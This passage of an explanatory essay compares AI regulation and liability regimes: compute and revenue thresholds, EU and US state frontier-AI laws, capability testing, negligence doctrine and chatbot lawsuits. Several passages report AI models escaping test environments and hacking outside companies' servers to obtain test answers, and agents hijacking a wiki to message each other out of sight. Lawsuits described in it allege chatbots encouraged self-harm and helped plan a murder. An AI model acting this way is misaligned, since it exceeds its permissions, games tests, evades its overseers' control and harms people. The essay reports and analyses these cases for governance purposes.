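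A purpose test works better on the people who make these variants than on the original developer. Someone who trains a model to produce nudes of a particular actress has "adapted" it for that use under the UK offence, and probably said so in the model's description. A hosting site is exempt only until it knows what it is storing, and must then remove it promptly. But many of the people who make variants are anonymous or live abroad, and outside the UK the offence applies only to UK nationals and organisations.

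The original developer's position is less certain. If a reasonable person thought that the developer had supplied the model for this use, it would have to show that it took "all reasonable steps". It could point only to precautions it took before release, such as removing nude pictures from the training data. A court might accept those as the only steps available, which would make the duty lighter for a developer that gives up control of its model. Or it might decide that a model this easy to misuse should not have been released for download. That could amount to a ban on some open-weight models, and Parliament did not openly debate such a ban.

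The law can still target the person who makes the picture. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares the laws on sexual deepfakes in several countries. Under a 2025 law, the Data (Use and Access) Act, anyone in England and Wales who creates an intimate image of a person without that person's consent commits a crime. South Korea goes further and punishes possessing or watching such images with up to three years in prison. These laws apply whether or not the model is open-weight. But when someone makes a picture at home and never shares it, there is no company to notice, and the police may never learn that it exists.

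## Can the law regulate what a model is able to do instead of what it is used for?

A law can set a capability threshold, which gives developers extra duties based on what their models can do. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, or guide a novice through making a nerve agent, its developer owes those duties even if no customer has used it for either purpose. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws based on this idea. Their legislators still had to specify some things in advance, starting with how to decide which models to examine.

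### From a trigger to a safeguard

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can take experts weeks, and most models are far too weak to justify it. These laws therefore begin with a trigger, a simple figure used to select a few models or companies. The usual trigger is the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can estimate before training begins.

The selected developer then evaluates its model. Testers might ask it questions that trained virologists find hard, or tell it to break into a simulated company network. The results determine which safeguards the model needs. A model that fails at hacking may go on sale with ordinary filters, while one that succeeds may need identity checks on customers, monitoring for attacks and much stronger protection against theft of its parameters.

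*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to define their own thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and the EU also leaves most of this to them. For example, a developer might decide that a model is dangerous at hacking if it can take over a certain test network in at least half of its attempts. If a new model succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts, the developer must apply the safeguards it has promised for this level. The developer chose the test network, the pass mark and the safeguards, and the legislature chose only what triggers the law's requirements. The numerical thresholds in the statutes are therefore mainly compute thresholds, while the capability thresholds are in company documents.

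### Counting operations

To estimate training computation, one multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the developer trains the model, and then by six. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when training corrects the error. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

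(400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) × 6 = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Training the model in the example would take 3.6 × 10^25 operations, slightly fewer than the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and California's is 10^26, so the developer would have extra duties in the EU but none under SB 53. To reach California's threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens.

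Neither number marks the point where danger begins. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the EU chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models of the time. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) found nothing in the machine-learning literature to suggest that models above 10^26 are particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. They accept that the law routinely uses rough proxies, but argue that this one is getting worse.

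They give the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It improved on earlier models mainly by reasoning at length before it answered, and it did better the longer it reasoned. Computation spent on answering does not count towards a training threshold. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

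Measuring the computation used in training has also become harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count failed training runs and the computation another model used to write training data. The second question can decide whether a model is covered. If a 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens of training data, at two operations per parameter per token, it uses 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is most of the EU's threshold, before the new model's training has started. Two states with the same threshold could answer differently, so that the same model is covered in only one of them.

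Falling costs are another problem for any fixed threshold. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. These are the costs of running a model, so they do not directly measure how quickly a training threshold goes out of date. But some of the saving probably comes from small models that can now do what only large ones could before, and small models generally take less computation to train.

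A fixed compute threshold can become too lax and too strict at the same time. Suppose a dangerous ability now takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP of training, and this amount falls by two-thirds every year. After one year a developer could produce the ability with 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, below California's threshold, and after three years with 7.4 × 10^24, below the EU's. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let more companies train unremarkable models above both thresholds.

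The EU at least lets developers contest the result of its 10^25 threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets this test. The developer can rebut it by showing, based on the model's capabilities, that it does not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge (2025)).

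The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, test results, access to tools and the number of users. Designation could cover a small but very capable model like o1-mini. However, the Commission has to notice the model first, and designation is slower and easier to dispute than applying a numerical threshold.

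### Picking out the company

The three American states use thresholds for both computation and revenue. SB 53 places most of its duties on a "large frontier developer", defined as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Brookings, this covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. New York originally defined large developers by computation but switched to California's revenue figure in 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

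Revenue is easy to verify, and the condition spares small firms. But revenue is a poor measure of how capable a company's models are. A start-up that had raised $3 billion from investors and sold nothing could train the most capable model in the world and still have only the lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the computation figure and regulate the company. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI, which would include the start-up. They compare this with regulating banks, whose products change too quickly for a law to address each one. Frontier companies change more slowly than their models do, and a legislator without technical training can keep track of the companies.

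They also argue that some of the danger doesn't come from any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method, or hire someone who sabotages its security. It might run hundreds of small models as a team, each far below the threshold. They don't want a dangerous capability to be the trigger either, because a company that became subject to the law only when it discovered that its model could design a pathogen would have a reason not to let a virologist test it.

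A company trigger, however, is better at catching the first dangerous model of a kind than later ones, because the companies that spend the most will usually reach a new ability first. A much smaller company may produce the tenth such model two years later for a fraction of the price, and the trigger may miss it. California's legislature acknowledged in the findings at the start of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

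| Trigger | Where it applies | Case it could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | EU, as a presumption | A smaller model that reasons for longer |
| Designation by the Commission | EU | A dangerous model that officials have not noticed |
| 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | California, New York, Illinois | A rich laboratory with nothing to sell |
| $1 billion in annual research spending | Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | A cheap copy of last year's best model |

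### What selected developers have to do

EU law places some duties on every developer of a general-purpose model. Article 53 of the AI Act requires technical documentation, information for the companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, though developers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two (Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024)). Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

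Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has met the condition for systemic risk or will meet it. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk (Taylor Wessing). Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

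Those duties are broad, so in July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice drafted by independent experts. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer defines tiers for each risk, mainly by measurable capabilities, decides which tier its model has reached, and sets out the safeguards for each tier. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

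SB 53 relies more on publication. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it measures and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally. The law protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a danger.

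New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows the Californian law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a substantially rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new version dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. It also creates an office that can add reporting requirements by regulation, and large developers must register with that office and share its costs.

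Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage of auditors, because accountants rarely understand AI safety and AI researchers rarely have audit experience.

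| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not annual, but the Commission can evaluate models | No | No | Every year |
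| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which in large part means following its own framework. A company with a modest framework could therefore pass every year. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. If a company has annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum penalty in California is $1 million, or 0.01% of that revenue, while the EU could fine it $300 million.

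The American laws make more sense as a way of gathering information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which legislators may entrench the wrong rules if they act early, but may be too late if they wait. If developers have to disclose what they find, the next law can draw on better evidence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

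### Short lists of catastrophes

A developer that has to look for "catastrophic risk" needs to know what counts as a catastrophe, so these laws also contain lists. SB 53 requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

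- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York and Illinois copied this definition. Like a prohibited-use list, it limits the law to a fixed set of terms, though these are much broader than the EU's banned practices. A developer doesn't need to guess who will want a weapon or which software an attacker will choose.

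The list still has gaps. If a chatbot encouraged 51 people to kill themselves in 51 separate conversations, this would not qualify because there would be no single incident. If a criminal gang steered a model step by step through a cyberattack that cost $2 billion, the attack might not qualify because the gang's involvement might count as human oversight. The millions of sexualised images that Grok produced would not qualify either. Legislators chose to leave out ordinary harms, which other laws partly cover, but the gap for the gang's attack looks more like a drafting mistake.

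The EU's Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory must also search for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It considers the model's characteristics, what is known about similar models and any information from the Commission, and decides which of these risks are systemic. This comes closer than any list of prohibited uses to requiring someone to look for risks the legislature missed.

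The Code's examples of what to consider include public mental health and non-consensual intimate images. It therefore mentioned the harm in the Grok scandal about five months before it happened, and xAI had signed this chapter. But the search depends on how well the company carries it out. xAI could also have argued that the harm fell outside the legal definition, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and nudification apps produce such images with much weaker models.

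### Can testers measure a dangerous ability?

Hacking is probably the easiest dangerous ability to measure, because testers can see whether the model got in. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network built for practising attacks, and this one was secured against attack and had no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took it over unaided in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Until April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

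The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Switching off the safeguards was right for this purpose, since a capability test should show what someone who stole or jailbroke the models could do with them. The missing defenders and the error matter more, because they make the result weaker evidence of what the models could do against a real company whose staff would notice an intruder. The institute still considers that the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models.

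The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on this range. Yet in July it was one of two OpenAI models that escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other model was more powerful and may have done the difficult part. Still, a model that fails the hardest test can evidently take part in a serious attack, so passing such a test is better evidence of danger than failing it is of safety.

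Biology is harder to test, because a dangerous answer is useful only to someone who can carry it out in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. The tasks together resembled the steps for producing a virus. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

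This trial is better evidence than a written test, but it doesn't show that AI gave no help. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect, and the AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The models were also from mid-2025, and developers released stronger ones during the months it took to run and publish the trial. If a law required safeguards only after evidence of this quality was available, it would always be regulating the previous generation of models.

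### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the whole approach in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster's message tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may be harmless, and the model has no access to the link or the recipient. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse with making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. In their view, defences belong mostly where the attack arrives, such as in email filters and browsers.

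Ball and Ramakrishnan partly agree. They write that safety is often a property of the systems and processes around a model, and that keeping a widely used model safe takes continuous monitoring. The laboratory trial is consistent with this, since the information the models could provide did not noticeably improve the novices' laboratory work.

The argument is strongest when the ability is common and the harm comes from the context. Fraudsters could write persuasive emails before ChatGPT, so a capability threshold for good prose would be absurd. The argument is weaker when the ability is scarce. Very few people can find an unknown flaw in a hardened network, and if a model can do it for $168, many people who lacked only the skill could carry out an attack. The risk then depends on the number of attackers as well as the defender's context.

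In the EU and the three states, crossing a threshold mainly obliges the developer to test the model, take precautions and disclose information, so the threshold also doesn't have to settle whether the model is safe. The precautions can include monitoring how people use the model. Some harms have no context that someone other than the developer could manage. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a use-based law makes little sense if the danger is that the system will deceive or blackmail its own user. The model acquires that tendency during training, and the user can't detect it.

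However, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most everyday harms, and thresholds do nothing about those that don't require frontier abilities. An employer can rank CVs unfairly with a model trained using far fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations. Someone with 20 photographs and a home computer can train an image model to make fake nudes of a neighbour. A companion chatbot doesn't need advanced abilities to keep a lonely teenager talking until three in the morning. A larger model might do less harm in some of these cases, because its developer can better afford safeguards.

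### Harm before anyone uses the model

A list of prohibited uses applies only when someone puts a model to a listed use, and a hiring or lending rule applies only when an employer or a bank is involved. In the summer of 2026, harm occurred without a listed use, an employer or a bank. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped from a sealed test environment (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The models found previously unknown software flaws and combined them with stolen passwords to enter Hugging Face's servers in search of the answers to a security test.

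Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and reported on 30 July that some Claude models had entered the systems of three outside companies during cybersecurity tests. The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by the next day (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

No customer had asked for any of this, and no intended purpose covered it. A legislature could have banned hacking by AI, but the ban would not have specified how a developer should build a test environment. Article 55 applies more naturally because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks from a model's development, release or use (Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). SB 53 likewise covers development and internal use. The EU's Code already included loss of control and cyberattacks, and SB 53 already listed evading the developer's control.

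The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

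Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports a dispute over whether the Act applies at all. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before its release, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception (IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). A company can therefore argue that the Act does not cover a break-in during a pre-release test, however serious.

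There are at least three replies. First, the word "development" in Article 55 would have little effect if nothing that happened before release could count. Second, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and another company's servers are certainly part of the real world. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned to test anything on Hugging Face. Third, the exclusion would not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if it was already on the European market when the test took place, and it had apparently been released by the time of the disclosure. The unreleased model is a harder case, though one could argue that OpenAI owed the duty for Sol and breached it by testing the two models together.

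If the companies' argument succeeds, the EU's law on the most capable models will not apply to them when they are least understood. The exclusion is meant to let researchers experiment without filling in forms. That is sensible for a university training a small model, but much less sensible for a test in which a developer instructs its strongest system to hack something.

California's law has no such exclusion, but its definition of a reportable incident may not have covered the break-ins anyway. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the statute defines that risk by more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and nobody has reported anything near this. The only other category that might apply is a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls and thereby shows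 a materially increased catastrophic risk, but lawyers could dispute whether exploiting a software flaw is deception. The law was supposed to collect warnings like an escape that hurt nobody, and Singer and colleagues say California still needs better information about serious incidents.

For now, regulators depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in "from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web. The Commission's AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to some models. This has begun to change, and the EU's cybersecurity agency is now testing one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*).

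OpenAI has also filed an incident report about a different case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to message each other (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The Commission's spokesman would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it "without undue delay".

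## What would a duty of care ask of developers?

A duty to take reasonable steps against harm can apply to any developer, including one whose models fall below a capability threshold. Courts in the United States and Britain developed a general duty of this kind, the law of negligence, long before AI. California also has the duty in a statute, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) summarises as making everyone responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill".

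### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a chatbot tells a man to take ten times the right dose of a heart drug, and he spends a month in hospital. To win a negligence case against the developer, he has to prove four things. The developer must have owed him a duty, meaning the law required it to consider people in his position. It must have breached that duty by taking less than reasonable care, for example by never testing the chatbot on questions about doses. The breach must have caused the injury, so he loses if he would have taken the same dose on a friend's advice. Finally, he must have suffered damage, so he would have no claim if he had noticed the mistake before swallowing the tablets, however careless the developer was.

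A negligence claim requires harm, so negligence law usually applies after the harm has happened. If an AI agent escapes from a test environment and damages nothing, nobody can sue for negligence.

### The barge and the formula

The best-known test for breach comes from an American case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The man in charge of her had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether his absence was careless. He compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. On this test it is negligent to omit a precaution if:

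*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand thought that in a crowded wartime harbour it was fair to expect somebody on board during working hours.

Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so the relevant probability is how much the precaution reduces the chance of harm. Suppose a developer faces a 3% chance of causing $200 million in harm, and a $2 million safeguard would cut that chance to 1%. The safeguard would prevent 2% of $200 million, or $4 million, in expected harm. That is more than it costs, so omitting it is negligent. The developer can then consider further safeguards.

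| Safeguard | Cost | Chance of harm | Expected harm prevented | Negligent to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests | $2 million | From 3% to 1% | $4 million | Yes |
| Second filter | $2 million | From 1% to 0.5% | $1 million | No |
| Staff who check flagged accounts | $300,000 | From 1% to 0.8% | $400,000 | Yes |

A developer that installs the first filter and employs the staff has taken reasonable care under this test, even if the remaining 0.8% chance of harm comes true, because the duty requires only worthwhile precautions. Juries rarely do this arithmetic and usually consider what a reasonable person would have done, but the formula is useful because it shows what a developer would need to know.

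### When nobody knows the probability

The developer would mainly need to know the probability of harm, and a use that nobody has imagined doesn't have one. The $2 million filter is worth installing if it lowers the chance of the $200 million harm by more than one percentage point. An engineer who cannot tell whether the reduction would be a tenth of a point or five points can say only that the filter prevents between $200,000 and $10 million of expected harm, which is not enough to decide whether to install it. Setting the probability at zero would be worse, because some of the product's many users will certainly do something that the developer did not think of.

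However, some precautions work against many uses at once. Suppose a monitoring team costs $2 million and lowers the chance of each of ten unrelated $200 million harms by 0.2 percentage points. The team prevents an expected $400,000 of harm from each, which would not justify its cost alone, but $4 million across all ten. A developer can estimate this benefit from how often its users have surprised it before, without knowing what the next surprise will be. A model's generality therefore makes general precautions easier to justify, even though it makes specific ones hard to choose. But the estimate is only as good as the developer's record of past surprises, which contains no data on catastrophes that have never happened.

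### Burns, oil and the kind of harm

Courts usually require only that a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. In 1958 two boys in Edinburgh explored a manhole that Post Office workers had left open under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell in, and its vapour exploded and badly burned one of the boys, who was eight. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) that it was enough that a child could foreseeably have been burned by a lamp.

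A case from Sydney had the opposite result. Oil that a ship had carelessly spilled in the harbour caught fire and damaged a wharf. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), the Privy Council, a court of appeal in London, accepted evidence that the ship's engineers could not have known that the oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the slipways, but that was a different kind of damage, so the ship's operator was not liable for the fire.

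California's Supreme Court takes a similar approach when it decides whether a duty exists. It considers whether a general category of careless conduct is likely enough to result in "the kind of harm experienced", rather than whether this defendant could have predicted this injury.

A duty of care therefore requires much less foresight than a list of prohibited uses, because it depends mostly on foreseeing kinds of harm, which experts have identified fairly well, rather than particular uses. In the case of the lonely man who came to believe he had discovered a new physics, a court might find it enough that the developer could have foreseen psychological harm to people who trust a humanlike program too much.

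But the result depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. The man's lawyer would call it psychiatric injury, and the developer's would call it a delusion about physics. In the English case *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a narrow description defeated a factory worker's claim. A lid had slid into a vat of very hot liquid, and a chemical reaction threw the liquid over him. The Court of Appeal held that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not. It is hard to see why the boy in Edinburgh should have won and the factory worker should have lost.

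### The lawsuits over self-harm

American courts are now applying these principles to chatbots. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in Florida in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion service. She sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of her claims to go ahead, including negligence. Under Florida law, a duty of care arises when someone's conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others, and the judge found that Garcia's allegations were sufficient to support one. She also allowed claims that the app was a defective product, but only where they concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

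This kind of ruling means only that the case could succeed if the allegations are true. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the evidence and no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

Adam Raine was 16 and had started using ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, for schoolwork. After he killed himself in April 2025, his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of the messages in his conversations for self-harm but that nothing stopped the conversations. In its reply in November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed, among other things, his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

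The argument that this use was unforeseeable looks weak, because a company that builds software to detect messages about self-harm has evidently foreseen that some users will be at risk of self-harm. OpenAI has better arguments on breach and causation, since it can point to what ChatGPT did right and argue that the boy was already ill.

The families face another obstacle, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, for which others are liable only in special circumstances. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they were advising. The same court had earlier held, in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), that a therapist whose patient threatens to kill someone has a duty to take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. A chatbot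 is neither a pastor nor a therapist, though people confide in it as if it were. The families can reply that the chatbot's own answers made things worse. That is probably the better way to see their case, because courts impose a duty much more readily on someone who adds to a danger than on someone who fails to help.

Newer cases also concern harms other than suicide. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal campaign group, announced three suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man's claim that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. Law360's *ChatGPT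 Murder Plot* describes another complaint, alleging that ChatGPT helped a woman in North Carolina plan to murder her husband.

These are allegations, and the newer cases are at an early stage. Still, the woman's parents could sue without waiting for a legislature to add medication schedules to a list of uses. The disadvantage is that OpenAI may wait years to learn what the law required of it in 2026.

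California has made one group of cases easier. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), SB 1119, which the governor signed in September 2026, lets a child, or a parent on the child's behalf, sue if a companion chatbot's operator breaks the law's rules and the child suffers actual harm as a result.

### Defects instead of carelessness

The EU has chosen a form of liability that doesn't require carelessness. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and states expressly that software, including AI, is a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that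 the law requires. Taking precautions doesn't excuse a company whose product fails that test.

The Directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose documents. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link when either is likely. The maker of a component can also be liable, so if a fault in the underlying model causes the start-up's companion chatbot to harm a user, the user may be able to sue the model's developer as well as the start-up.

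Foresight still matters. A court has to consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, and for a general-purpose model this is as hard to determine as it was under the AI Act. A company can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has excluded this defence. Developers may well rely on it for harms such as delusions linked to chatbot use, at least for the period before doctors began to report them.

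The Directive also limits the types of damage it covers to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that a person doesn't use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so a woman whose CV the screener marked down has to rely on other laws.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more of these cases. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault. A victim would still have had to prove that the company had breached a duty of care. But if the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, the court could presume that it had, and the company would have had to prove otherwise. This would have helped a job applicant who could show careless testing but could not trace its effect through billions of parameters. The Commission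 announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on the national laws of the 27 member states.

### American attempts to put the duty in a statute

Negligence law already applies, so the best reason for a legislature to write a separate duty for AI is that a public authority could enforce it before anyone is hurt. California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 would have let the attorney general sue over an imminent threat to public safety. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage (West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). They would also have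 had to publish a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and not release it if the risk was unreasonable.

The bill passed the State Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. He said it could therefore give the public a "false sense of security" (Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024)). He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting.

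The first objection was a good one, and the falling cost of training has strengthened it. But it applies to how the bill selected developers, not to the duty of reasonable care. Ordinary negligence law has no compute threshold and applies to small and large models alike. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26. By then the legislature had dropped the bill's liability provisions, according to the headline of Winshell (2025), *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. That suggests the burden on developers mattered at least as much as the threshold. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi considered even SB 1047's burden modest, since the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

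New York's legislature passed a more direct version, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It forbade large developers to release a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model that committed something like a crime with little human involvement. The governor required amendments before signing the bill, and the final version left out the ban.

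The removal changed what a court would decide. Suppose a company's framework allows it to release a model that can break into half of a set of test networks, and the company follows the framework. Under the original Act, the attorney general could have argued that the release was still unreasonable. Under the version New York enacted, the company has a strong defence, because its main obligations are to publish and follow a framework.

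California returned to the question of care in 2026 with SB 813, which requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", private auditors with expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page does not require any developer to hire one, and failing to meet one of the resulting standards does not by itself make a developer liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a properly conducted audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the developer can show the jury a good audit, but the victim can still try to show that the developer was careless.

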